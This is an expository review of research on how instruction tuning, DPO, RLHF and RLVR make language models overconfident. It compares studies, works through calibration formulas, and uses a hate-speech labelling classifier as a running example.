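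Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their ECE as covering all four options, but the published values fit an ECE computed only on the chosen answer better. Gemma 3 4B answered 58% of the questions correctly with its template. Even if it had been completely certain every time, its error over all four options would have been about 0.21 by the formula above, half the value in the table. If the published values do describe the chosen answer, GPT-4's figures have to be doubled to be comparable. On that basis, GPT-4's error rose by roughly 13 points, close to the 16-point average for the six open models.

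The ECEs in the table also imply that some of the chat models had close to 100% confidence on nearly every question. A model with 100% confidence in every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate. Gemma 3 4B got 41.9% of the questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.421. Gemma 3 27B got 25.5% wrong with an ECE of 0.245, and Qwen3 4B got 27.0% wrong with an ECE of 0.242. Within each family the larger chat model has the smaller ECE, but in the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families this seems to be mainly because it makes fewer mistakes. The Llama models were less overconfident, with an ECE of about half the error rate.

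### More confidence without more accuracy

When accuracy and confidence both rise, it is hard to say how much of the extra confidence the model has earned. The question is easier to settle where accuracy stays the same. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, tested the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, grade-school science (ARC-Easy) and common sense (CommonsenseQA). They normalised the probabilities of the M candidate answers and summarised the model's doubt as an entropy:

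$$H=-\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M}p_j\log p_j}{\log M}$$

H is 1 when the model spreads its probability evenly over the answers and 0 when it puts everything on one of them.

On MMLU, post-training made two of the models more confident but barely changed their accuracy. Qwen2.5's accuracy went from 71.8% to 71.7%, while its entropy fell from 0.43 to 0.13 and its calibration error rose from 0.044 to 0.213. Mistral's accuracy went from 59.6% to 59.7%, while its entropy fell from 0.68 to 0.33 and its calibration error rose from 0.012 to 0.223.

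ECE rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by between half a point (Llama on ARC-Easy) and 21 points (Mistral on MMLU). Accuracy improved significantly in four combinations and fell significantly in one, Qwen2.5 on CommonsenseQA, from 85.2% to 82.5%. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, Proskurina and colleagues report a much lower calibration error than Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do (0.005 compared with 0.066). But the two studies found nearly the same increase after post-training, 5.4 points in one and 5.1 in the other (with the plain prompt).

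The result was different when Proskurina and colleagues asked the models to state how likely their answers were to be correct. The calibration error of these estimates fell in six of the nine combinations, because the base models had often given figures that were far too low. On ARC-Easy, base Llama was right 82% of the time but stated an average confidence of 49%. The chat version's confidence rose here too, to 90%, but this brought it closer to its accuracy, which was still 82%.

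Proskurina and colleagues also had each model write five explanations for each answer, and measured how much wording the five shared. The chat models' explanations were more alike than the base models' in all nine combinations. On CommonsenseQA, the difference persisted when they compared only questions where both versions chose the same answer and cut the explanations to equal length. A chat model's repeated replies may therefore provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, which matters to anyone who measures confidence by agreement among samples. But similar wording isn't a reliable sign of overconfidence, because on individual questions a fall in entropy often came with more varied wording.

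### Languages outside the tuning data

Instruction tuning can raise a model's confidence even in a language absent from the tuning data, so the increase is not limited to material that resembles the training examples. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three base models on public sets of instructions with example answers and tested them on GlobalMMLU, which has MMLU questions in 42 languages. The tuning data contained no Yoruba, a West African language, but tuning raised the models' confidence on the Yoruba questions while hardly changing their accuracy.

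The averages over all 42 languages show a similar pattern:

| Model and tuning data | Accuracy, base to tuned | ECE, base to tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu 3 data | 43.1% to 44.0% | 0.023 to 0.073 |
| Mistral 7B, Tülu 3 data | 35.4% to 39.1% | 0.041 to 0.066 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Tülu 3 data | 32.6% to 35.9% | 0.051 to 0.185 |
| Gemma 2 2B, OpenHermes data | 32.6% to 37.2% | 0.051 to 0.317 |

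The two Gemma models start from the same base model, so the choice of example answers alone made a difference of 13 points. None of the models in the table went through RLHF, so training on example answers can be enough to cause overconfidence.

Huang and colleagues describe the gains in accuracy as marginal or non-existent, which is fair for Llama on GlobalMMLU but not for their second benchmark, MMLU-ProX. This benchmark covers 29 languages and has up to ten options per question. Gemma's accuracy on it rose from 13.7% to 25.3% with the OpenHermes data. Post-training usually increases calibration error, but on MMLU-ProX it slightly reduced Mistral's, from an ECE of 0.150 to 0.132 with one dataset and 0.129 with the other, while accuracy rose by 4 and 7 points. Mistral's base version was already poorly calibrated on these questions, which left more room for improvement.

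### Sensitivity to the wording of a question

Overconfidence would matter less to the moderator's team if the chat model's wrong labels still had lower confidence than its correct ones. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested for this separation in the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, using 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets. They sampled 12 answers to each question and measured how widely the answers differed in meaning, treating a wide spread as low confidence. They call the result calibration, but they report AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, not whether the model is overconfident.

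When Cox and colleagues drew all 12 samples from one wording of the question, AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.875 for the base model and 0.792 for the chat model. On Natural Questions, it was 0.778 for the base model and 0.681 for the chat model. When they spread the 12 samples over six paraphrases of each question, the base model's scores hardly changed, but the chat model's rose to 0.836 on TriviaQA and 0.731 on Natural Questions, closing about half the gap on both.

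Cox and colleagues conclude that post-training may make a model overfit to the exact wording of a question. A chat model might give much the same answer 12 times to one phrasing and a different answer to another. Agreement on a single phrasing would then overstate how settled the answer is. The evidence comes from one small model released in 2023. Each version's AUROC also depends on which questions it got wrong, so part of the gap could reflect a different mix of mistakes. Still, if the finding holds for newer models, a stricter review threshold would catch fewer of the moderator's wrong labels than with the base model.

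### From exam questions to text labels

These comparisons all use exam or trivia questions, and Proskurina and colleagues list the restriction to multiple choice as a limitation of their work. The results could differ for labelling posts. On an exam, a model is unsure mainly when it lacks a fact, whereas Cook and Song expect doubt about a label to come mainly from ambiguity. An exam with an agreed answer key also can't show whether a model is overconfident about posts on which annotators disagree.

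The base model may also be poorly calibrated on hate speech to begin with. On MMLU it only has to continue a familiar kind of document, but given a moderator's rulebook and no examples, it may apply the labels badly and with the wrong confidence. Post-training might then improve calibration by teaching the model to follow the rules. The 13-point increase on MMLU is therefore not a good estimate for hate speech, and a team that needs a figure would have to measure it on its own labelled posts.

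### What is known about closed models

The leading closed models have no public base version, so outsiders can't make this comparison and can only examine the finished model. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested calibration on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. Overconfidence can therefore differ greatly between two generations of finished models. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o Mini on 45.7%. This doesn't prove overconfidence, since those answers might all be right, but no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones when they all have the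 same confidence.

For the newest models, a commonly published figure is how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, which in its current version has 3,000 open-answer questions of fact. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining:

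$$\text{guessing rate}=\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{declined questions}}$$

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% rate means it answered about 5% of them wrongly and declined about 37%.

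A guessing rate doesn't measure calibration, because it is calculated without the model's confidence in its answers. Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines the other 20. Its guessing rate is 50%, because it answered 20 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. If it gave each of its 80 answers a confidence of 75%, it was perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 80 were right. If it gave each of them 99%, it was overconfident by 24 points, but its guessing rate was still 50%. A classifier that has to label every post has a guessing rate of 100%, however good its probabilities are.

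The guessing rate depends on how sure a model has to be before it answers, and the best threshold depends on how serious a mistake is. The benchmark's overall index rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals, with a score of zero when right and wrong answers are equal in number. Under that rule, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A perfectly calibrated model that answered in exactly those cases would still give some wrong answers, so its guessing rate would be above zero.

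This willingness to answer can change quickly between releases. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. It revised its questions in October, removing some, adding others and correcting ambiguous ones. On the revised set, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Without the base models, outsiders can't tell how much of either change came from post-training.

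## Which training stage does the damage?

Outsiders can't separate the stages of a closed model, but some developers of open models publish the weights after each stage, and researchers can also run the stages themselves. Studies that compare the stages disagree. Some find that instruction tuning makes a model overconfident and that preference training adds little. Others find that instruction tuning does little harm, or even improves calibration, and attribute the damage to DPO and reinforcement learning.

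### The case against instruction tuning

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) argued early on, in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, that instruction tuning harms calibration. They tuned the base model LLaMA 7B on two sets of instructions with answers, cut to the same size: Alpaca, which an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written seed tasks, and OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote. They then measured ECE on ordinary text, on names in Wikipedia passages and on MMLU, using token probabilities as the confidence.

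Training on Alpaca did the most harm to calibration, while accuracy stayed roughly stable. Training on OpenAssistant did less harm. On MMLU, the OpenAssistant model was better calibrated than the base model after one epoch (one pass through the training data), perhaps because it had learned to follow the test's instructions, but its ECE rose quickly in later epochs. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca is worse because its answers are more alike, and they show that OpenAssistant's answers vary more in meaning. They describe this explanation as mostly intuition, and comparing two datasets that differ in many ways can't confirm it.

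The damage also depended on the tuning method. Full fine-tuning changes all the model's weights, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. LoRA did much less damage, and ECE under LoRA often changed by only about 0.001 from one epoch to the next.

For RLHF, Zhu and colleagues trained a reward model on answers ranked by GPT-4, then ran PPO for three epochs on the model they had tuned with Alpaca. ECE did not get significantly worse. They concluded that RLHF might do no further harm to a model that has already been instruction-tuned.

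The multilingual study by Huang, Lu and colleagues, whose models became overconfident without any preference training, supports the first half of this case.

### The case against preference training

Nakkiran and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They ran more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models on open-ended trivia and maths questions. They measured confidence by agreement among 50 sampled replies and scored calibration with SmoothECE, with the smoothing width fixed at 0.05 instead of chosen automatically.

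Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including models with under a billion parameters. Many of the chat models were overconfident. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about maths problems, because the most common answer was almost always right but too few of the replies reached it. Comparing a chat model that reasons with a base model that answers at once would therefore mix the effect of chat training with the effect of reply style.

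Most of these evaluations compare base models with finished chat models, so they can't show which stage is responsible. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with instruction tuning only, and one with instruction tuning followed by DPO. The last two come from Zephyr, an open project that built chat models on Mistral 7B. The DPO version was clearly the worst calibrated.

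This result fits their theory, which predicts calibration after any training with cross-entropy, including SFT, but makes no such prediction for DPO or reinforcement learning. However, the result comes from one model family and one set of tuning data. The DPO version had already gone through SFT, so the comparison shows what DPO adds to an instruction-tuned model, not what it would do to a base model.

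### Confident errors from base model to RLVR

Tülu 3 provides a longer series of checkpoints, because its developers published the weights of their Llama 3.1 8B model after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked each version 22,267 factual questions, many of them about obscure people and places. For this comparison they counted confident errors, which are wrong answers whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. For an answer of T tokens, that mean is:

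$$\bar p=\exp\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a wrong name probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90. The geometric mean is just over 0.95, so the answer counts as a confident error, although the whole name has a probability of only 0.86.

The last column of the table, calculated from the published results, shows how many of each version's confident answers were wrong:

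| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Confident and wrong | Confident and right | Wrong share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.28% (63 answers) | 6.49% | 4% |
| After SFT | 1.16% (258) | 13.25% | 8% |
| After DPO | 2.79% (621) | 21.29% | 12% |
| After RLVR | 3.83% (852) | 24.62% | 13% |

Confident errors rose at every stage, but so did confident correct answers, which nearly quadrupled overall. Even a model that became more confident only where justified would make more confident errors, because a few of its additional confident answers would be wrong. The share of confident answers that were wrong is therefore more informative than the number of errors. That share more than tripled, so high confidence became a less reliable sign of a correct answer.

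Even if 13% of a model's confident answers are wrong, that alone doesn't prove the model is overconfident. A three-token answer that just reaches the threshold has a probability of about 0.86, so a calibrated model would get about 14% of such answers wrong. But most confident answers should be well above the threshold, and a calibrated model would get fewer of those wrong.

Either side of the dispute could cite these figures. DPO added the most confident errors (363, compared with 195 for SFT and 231 for RLVR), but SFT had the largest relative effect, quadrupling the base model's count. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose by about 4 percentage points after SFT, about 4 more after DPO, and about 2 more after RLVR. On this evidence, the damage in Tülu 3 began with SFT and continued through every later stage.

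Huang, Li and colleagues also followed a Zephyr series from Mistral 7B through SFT to DPO, and counted 186, 13 and 655 confident errors respectively. The low SFT count is weak evidence that SFT reduces confident errors, because the three versions wrote answers of very different lengths. The base model's answers had about 3 tokens, the SFT version's about 10, and the DPO version's 30 to 40. A full sentence contains words such as "official" that the model could easily have replaced, and these lower the average probability. When they reduced the threshold to 0.80, the SFT version had slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 compared with 1,341).

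Length could also inflate the DPO version's count. If a 40-token reply repeats most of the question, nearly all its tokens are predictable. A model could give the crucial name a probability of only 0.3 and every other token a probability close to 1, and the geometric mean would still be 0.97. The Zephyr counts are therefore weak evidence about confidence in the facts. The Tülu 3 series is much easier to interpret because its answers stayed at about three tokens.

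The exact numbers also call for caution because *The Alignment Paradox* reports inconsistent results. Different tables list 38, 63 and 23 confident errors for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on what should be the same 22,267 questions. The chat version is about 10 points less accurate than the base version in one table and more than 10 points more accurate in another. A ratio such as "13.7 times as many confident errors" depends heavily on which small base count is used. The steady rise across the Tülu 3 stages seems more trustworthy than any particular ratio.

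A separate experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of DPO better. Huang, Li and colleagues trained a chat version of Mistral 7B with standard DPO for ten epochs. The model made 1,615 confident errors before training, 1,630 after one epoch and 2,409 after eight. Between the first and eighth epochs, ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.391 and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. The drop in accuracy explains about 4 of the 11 points of added calibration error, so most of the rest must come from higher confidence. However, ten epochs is an extreme amount of preference training, and Qwen3 8B did not show the same runaway growth in the gap between its top two logits.

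### Different training from the same starting point

In a series of published checkpoints, each stage uses different data as well as a different objective. Xie and colleagues tried to separate their effects by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data with each of three methods for 1,600 steps. They used SFT, DPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLVR.

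GRPO samples several answers to one prompt and compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

If a model samples eight labels for a post and six are right, each right label gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Training then makes the right labels more probable and the wrong ones less probable, with the same clipping as PPO.

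The data covered the seven tasks on which Xie and colleagues later tested the models, including yes-or-no reading questions, trivia, maths and AG News, which asks for the topic of a news article. Confidence was the normalised label probability for the classification tasks and the "Yes" probability for trivia and maths. The results were:

| Training | Accuracy, seven tasks | ECE, seven tasks | AUROC, seven tasks | ECE, AG News | AUROC, AG News |
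|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 | 0.132 | 0.750 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 | 0.022 | 0.842 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 | 0.108 | 0.700 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 | 0.101 | 0.751 |

SFT was by far the best on every measure. Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but the averages only partly support this. ECE fell under both methods. GRPO left the average AUROC almost unchanged, although it made separation worse on AG News. DPO lowered the average AUROC, but nearly all of the drop comes from the maths task, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. Without that task, the average is 0.812 before DPO and 0.811 after.

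Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE under GRPO and DPO to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if the model stays just as confident. This explanation fits the GRPO results well (accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8) but the DPO results less well (accuracy rose by 3.1 points and ECE fell by 4.6). The experiment clearly shows that SFT on these tasks can improve calibration, but it does not show GRPO or DPO making a calibrated model overconfident, because the starting model was already overconfident and, according to Xie and colleagues, had already gone through GRPO.

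A similar comparison comes closer to the moderator's problem. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained Qwen3 models of three sizes to label prompts "safe" or "unsafe". They used 500 examples from the OpenAI Moderation dataset and tested on the rest of that dataset and on XSTest, a separate set of prompts that they kept out of training. These are the averages over the three sizes:

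| Training | Accuracy, OpenAI Moderation | ECE, OpenAI Moderation | Accuracy, XSTest | ECE, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 79.4% | 0.193 | 79.8% | 0.189 |
| SFT | 86.5% | 0.042 | 83.0% | 0.090 |
| GRPO | 88.5% | 0.113 | 84.6% | 0.153 |

With GRPO, accuracy on OpenAI Moderation rose by 9 points and ECE fell by 8, so the models must have stayed about as confident as before. If they were overconfident at every level, their average confidence was about 99% at the start, nearly 100% after GRPO and about 91% after SFT. Yaldiz and colleagues saw the same pattern in a plot for the smallest model, where most confidences stayed close to 1 after GRPO but spread out after SFT.

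The models in this comparison differed in how they answered as well as in how they were trained. The SFT models gave a label at once, while the GRPO models wrote out their reasoning first. Once the reasoning concludes that a prompt is unsafe, the label "unsafe" is almost certain to follow, however doubtful the reasoning was. Some of GRPO's apparent overconfidence may therefore come from measuring the label's probability after the model has reached its conclusion. Yaldiz and colleagues did not test an SFT model that reasons or a GRPO model that answers at once, so we can't tell from their results how much of the effect comes from training and how much from reasoning.

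### Why DPO looks better than SFT in one study

One set of results seems to directly contradict the case against preference training. *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) proposed a version of DPO that gives less weight to preference pairs when the reasoning in the answers looks unstable. The baselines were models of 7 to 8 billion parameters trained with SFT and with ordinary DPO. Averaged over the paper's tasks, ECE was 0.112 after SFT and 0.101 after DPO, and the Brier score also improved, from 0.211 to 0.198. The modified version of DPO reached an ECE of 0.087.

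Abas and colleagues calculated these calibration scores from a verifier's probabilities rather than the trained model's own. They split each response into separate claims, and the verifier estimated the probability that each claim was correct. They recalibrated these estimates on held-out data, then used them together with confidence signals from a language model judge where available.

For the moderator, this would be like having a second model estimate how likely each of the first model's labels is to be right, and then checking the second model's estimates. The calibration error could fall because the first model had started to write answers that are easier to check. It would not show whether the first model gave "hateful" a probability of 70% or 99%. The slightly lower ECE after DPO is therefore compatible with DPO making a model's own label probabilities more extreme.

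### How far the other results can be reconciled

The remaining studies measure the trained model's own confidence, and their results conflict most sharply on SFT. SFT damaged calibration in Zhu and colleagues' experiment but reduced calibration error by almost four fifths in Xie and colleagues' experiment.

The most obvious difference is the training data. Xie and colleagues used correct answers to the kinds of question they later tested. Zhu and colleagues used Alpaca, which consists of general requests answered by another language model, so it teaches LLaMA little about how often a given MMLU answer is right. A moderator's team that tunes a model on its own labelled posts is using the same kind of data as Xie and colleagues. If it downloads a finished chat model, that model's instruction tuning is more like Zhu and colleagues'.

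Yaldiz and colleagues tested part of this explanation. SFT cut ECE by 78% on the dataset that supplied the training examples and by 52% on XSTest, which was new data but used the same two labels. The choice of instruction data can also make a large difference, as it did for the two Gemma models that Huang, Lu and colleagues tuned. But none of these studies tuned the same base model once on general instructions and once on correct task labels and compared the results, so it is reasonable to infer that the correct labels account for the difference, but this has not been shown directly.

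The starting models also differ. Zhu and colleagues began with a base model. Xie and colleagues began with a chat model that had an ECE of 0.163, and Yaldiz and colleagues used Qwen3 models that were already close to certain about most answers. SFT had a lot of overconfidence to remove in those models, and it might have done less for a well-calibrated base model. None of these studies applied the same SFT to both kinds of model. Xie and colleagues present their result as a way to repair a model after reinforcement learning. That describes it better than calling it a test of what instruction tuning does to a base model.

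Zhu and colleagues' finding that PPO did no further harm is easier to discount. They trained only a LoRA adapter in that stage, and their instruction-tuning experiments had shown that LoRA keeps ECE almost constant from one epoch to the next, so three more epochs of instruction tuning with an adapter might have looked harmless too. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was also about twenty times smaller for PPO than for instruction tuning with LoRA. They did not report how much the model's reward improved, so PPO may have changed the model very little.

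The ten-epoch DPO experiment makes this more plausible. One epoch on a model that was already overconfident added only 15 confident errors, while eight epochs added almost 800. If Huang, Li and colleagues had stopped after the first epoch, they could have concluded that preference training was harmless. This evidence is still indirect, because the experiment used DPO instead of PPO, with different models and data. None of these studies includes a direct test, which would repeat Zhu and colleagues' PPO stage with all the weights free to change.

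These studies also provide little evidence about RLHF in its original form, with PPO and human raters. Most of their evidence against "RLHF" concerns newer, related methods. Zhu and colleagues used PPO, but with rankings from GPT-4. The Mistral and Tülu 3 comparisons involve DPO and RLVR. Xie and colleagues' DPO pairs set a correct label against a randomly chosen wrong one, so they contain no human preferences. Abas and colleagues included a PPO baseline and some pairs ranked by people, but they measured the verifier's confidence.

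Differences in prompts may explain some of the disagreement. The chat template first appears at the instruction-tuning stage, so researchers who add it there can attribute its effect to SFT. Huang, Li and colleagues tested its effect in finished chat models by replacing it with a bare question. Confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral 7B, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3 8B and from 637 to 108 for Llama 3 8B. Huang, Li and colleagues stress that the remaining counts are 4 to 14 times those of the base models. But the template accounts for about half of the total increase over the base model for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen3 and 85% for Llama 3. This is a much larger share than Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found on MMLU, where most of the added calibration error came from the weights.

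How confidence is measured could matter just as much. Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement among sampled answers and found that the Zephyr model with SFT remained well calibrated. Huang, Li and colleagues found that the first-token entropy of a closely related SFT model was 37% lower than the base model's. These results can both be true, because after SFT a model might almost always begin with "The answer is" and still give different answers across samples. Multiple-choice answers leave no room for variation in wording, so a similar narrowing could appear directly as overconfidence in one letter. This would explain why Zhu and colleagues found damage on MMLU where Nakkiran and colleagues found little on open questions, but no study in this group applied both measures to the same checkpoints.

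*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) shows that the choice of score can reverse the apparent effect of SFT within one experiment. It compares several confidence scores before and after tuning by how well they rank answers, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the result for average token probability improved from 0.064 to 0.345 after full tuning, while the result for another score fell from 0.094 to −0.238, worse than a random order. On English-to-Afrikaans translation, that second score improved from 0.237 to 0.448. These figures measure ranking, not overconfidence, so they don't settle the dispute over ECE, but they show that a conclusion about SFT based on one score and one task may not hold for another.

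## Why would training on preferences make a model overconfident?

The studies of training stages measured overconfidence after instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, but these measurements don't explain why it occurs. An explanation has to start with the base model, whose label probabilities are usually close to how often it is right, even though its developers never train it to report this.

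### How pretraining produces calibration

Suppose a base model labels a large set of posts, each with two possible labels. It gives its preferred label a probability of 70% on every post but is right on only 60% of them. Its average cross-entropy loss is −0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3, or about 0.696. If the model lowered its confidence to 60% on every post, the loss would fall to 0.673. It could make this correction without learning anything about the individual posts, so extended training on cross-entropy should leave few errors of this kind.

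Nakkiran and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. Let c be the total probability of all replies with the most likely meaning. They consider adjustments that depend only on c. An adjustment assigns a number τ between −1 and 1 to each confidence level, multiplies the probability of every reply z with the most likely meaning by e to the power τ, and renormalises:

$$\tilde p(z\mid x)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}p(z\mid x)\,e^{\tau(c)} & \text{if } z \text{ has the most likely meaning}\\ p(z\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

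Lowering a confidence from 70% to 60% takes a τ of about −0.44. According to the theorem, a model is perfectly calibrated on a dataset if and only if no such adjustment lowers its cross-entropy loss on that dataset.

A short calculation shows why. Take the questions on which the model has confidence c, and let a be the fraction it gets right. The adjustment changes the average loss on these questions by

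$$\Delta L(\tau)=-a\tau+\log\big(1-c+c\,e^{\tau}\big)$$

At τ = 0, the slope of this function is c − a, the gap between confidence and accuracy. If the model is overconfident, the slope is positive and a small negative τ lowers the loss. If c equals a, the slope is zero, and because the function is convex, no value of τ lowers the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a model is nearly calibrated if and only if these adjustments could barely lower its loss.

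Nakkiran and colleagues rely on two conjectures to get from the theorem to the claim that real base models are calibrated. They assume that pretraining finds any loss-lowering adjustment that is easy for the network to learn, and does so separately for each kind of test question. They also argue that these adjustments are easy to learn when the model can predict, before writing anything, how its own answers will be distributed. They prove that a small circuit could carry out the adjustment from such predictions, which shows that a network could represent the adjustment but not that training would find it.

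They tested the second conjecture on Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a small LoRA adapter to predict the distribution of the model's final answers to maths problems from the question alone. The models were better calibrated in settings where the adapter predicted this distribution well. For a one-token label such as "hateful", the prediction should be trivial, because the model's confidence is itself a next-token probability.

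Training with cross-entropy can still produce a poorly calibrated model if it goes on too long. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers of image classifiers often keep training to improve accuracy after the held-out loss has started to rise, and that these classifiers can be badly overconfident. Repeated passes over a small instruction dataset could have the same effect, which would fit the rise in calibration error that Zhu and colleagues saw in later epochs.

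The theorem also holds for other proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, but the objectives of RLHF, DPO and RLVR are not proper scoring rules. Lowering a model's confidence may not improve its performance on these objectives, although Nakkiran and colleagues note that their theory doesn't rule out calibration after such training. Whether confidence should rise depends on what the new objective rewards.

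### How a slight preference becomes near-certainty

Suppose that before reward training the model gives "hateful" a probability q, and that the two labels earn rewards of r_H and r_N. RLHF then looks for the probability p that maximises the expected reward minus the penalty for moving away from q:

$$p\,r_H+(1-p)\,r_N-\beta\Big[p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\Big]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

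$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{q}{1-q}+\frac{r_H-r_N}{\beta}$$

With two labels, reward training adds the difference between their rewards, divided by β, to the starting log-odds. This follows from the exact solution used to derive DPO.

Suppose the starting model gives "hateful" 60%, and 60% of raters also prefer that label. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference in reward is then log(0.6/0.4), or ln 1.5, which is about 0.41. The starting odds are 1.5 to 1, and training multiplies them by 1.5 to the power 1/β:

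| β | Odds of "hateful" after training | Probability of "hateful" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 0.2 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 86 to 1 | 99% |

With β = 0.1, the model becomes as confident as if ten independent panels of raters had each favoured "hateful" by 60 to 40, when there was only one panel. "Hateful" is still the more likely label, so accuracy doesn't change. If 60% was the right confidence, the whole increase is overconfidence. Proskurina and colleagues found this pattern on MMLU for Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, whose confidence rose sharply while their accuracy hardly changed.

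The table shows the result of training to the optimum, but developers often stop earlier. The effect also depends on the size of the rewards, because only the ratio of the reward difference to β matters. A β of 0.1 can therefore restrain the model strongly in one project and weakly in another.

The details of each algorithm can sharpen the probabilities further. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF if many raters judge each pair of answers and the data record how they split. But if only one rater judges a pair, the preference looks unanimous, and the loss keeps falling as the model favours the chosen answer more strongly. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of answers, so tiny differences in reward can count as much as large ones. If half the answers in a group score 0.51 and half 0.49, their advantages are +1 and −1, just as they would be with scores of 1 and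 0. Xie and colleagues argue that repeated updates with even slight advantages eventually push probabilities close to certainty.

Xie and colleagues found this distribution of confidences in Qwen3-4B, a model its developers had already trained with reinforcement learning. When it judged its own answers to TriviaQA questions, about 25% of the answers had a confidence below 0.1, only about 6% had one between 0.1 and 0.9, and the rest had a higher one. After SFT on correct answers, about 82% had a confidence between 0.1 and 0.9. The log-odds formula predicts extreme confidences when β is small. But they didn't test the model before reinforcement learning, so they can't show that this stage produced the extreme confidences.

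### When rescaling can undo the sharpening

If reward training multiplied every log-odds by the same number, a user could divide by that number to recover the original confidence. Temperature scaling uses this idea, dividing all the logits by a constant T. In the example with β = 0.1, the final log-odds are 11 times the starting ones, so a T of 11 brings 99% back to 60%. The same T works for every post as long as the raters' preferences match the starting model's probabilities.

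It fails when the raters and the starting model disagree by different amounts on different posts. These three invented posts all use β = 0.1:

| Starting probability of "hateful" | Raters who prefer "hateful" | After reward training | After dividing by 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 99% | 60% |
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 51% |
| 40% | 60% | 97% | 58% |

Before training, the model was 60% confident on each of the first two posts. Its confidence now differs widely between them, so no single T can bring both back to 60%. On the third post, training changed the model's label. No value of T can reverse that, because dividing by a positive number never changes which label is more likely.

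Real chat models seem to have some damage of this second kind. When Xiao, Hou and colleagues applied temperature scaling to four of them, it removed 42% to 60% of the calibration error. Some of the remaining error could predate preference training, so not all of it can be attributed to that training changing the probabilities unevenly.

### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme form of this sharpening "preference collapse". In their example, 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. A model that only maximises reward gives the first answer every time, because that answer's reward is slightly higher, so its output doesn't reflect the preference of almost half the raters. Close splits are probably common. Xiao, Li and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 37% and 23% from two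 earlier projects that used trained labellers.

The KL penalty prevents complete collapse, but it pulls the model towards its starting point rather than the 51/49 split. The model can therefore misrepresent the raters' preferences even if the reward model describes them perfectly. Stopping early doesn't fully solve this, because training is still moving towards the wrong target.

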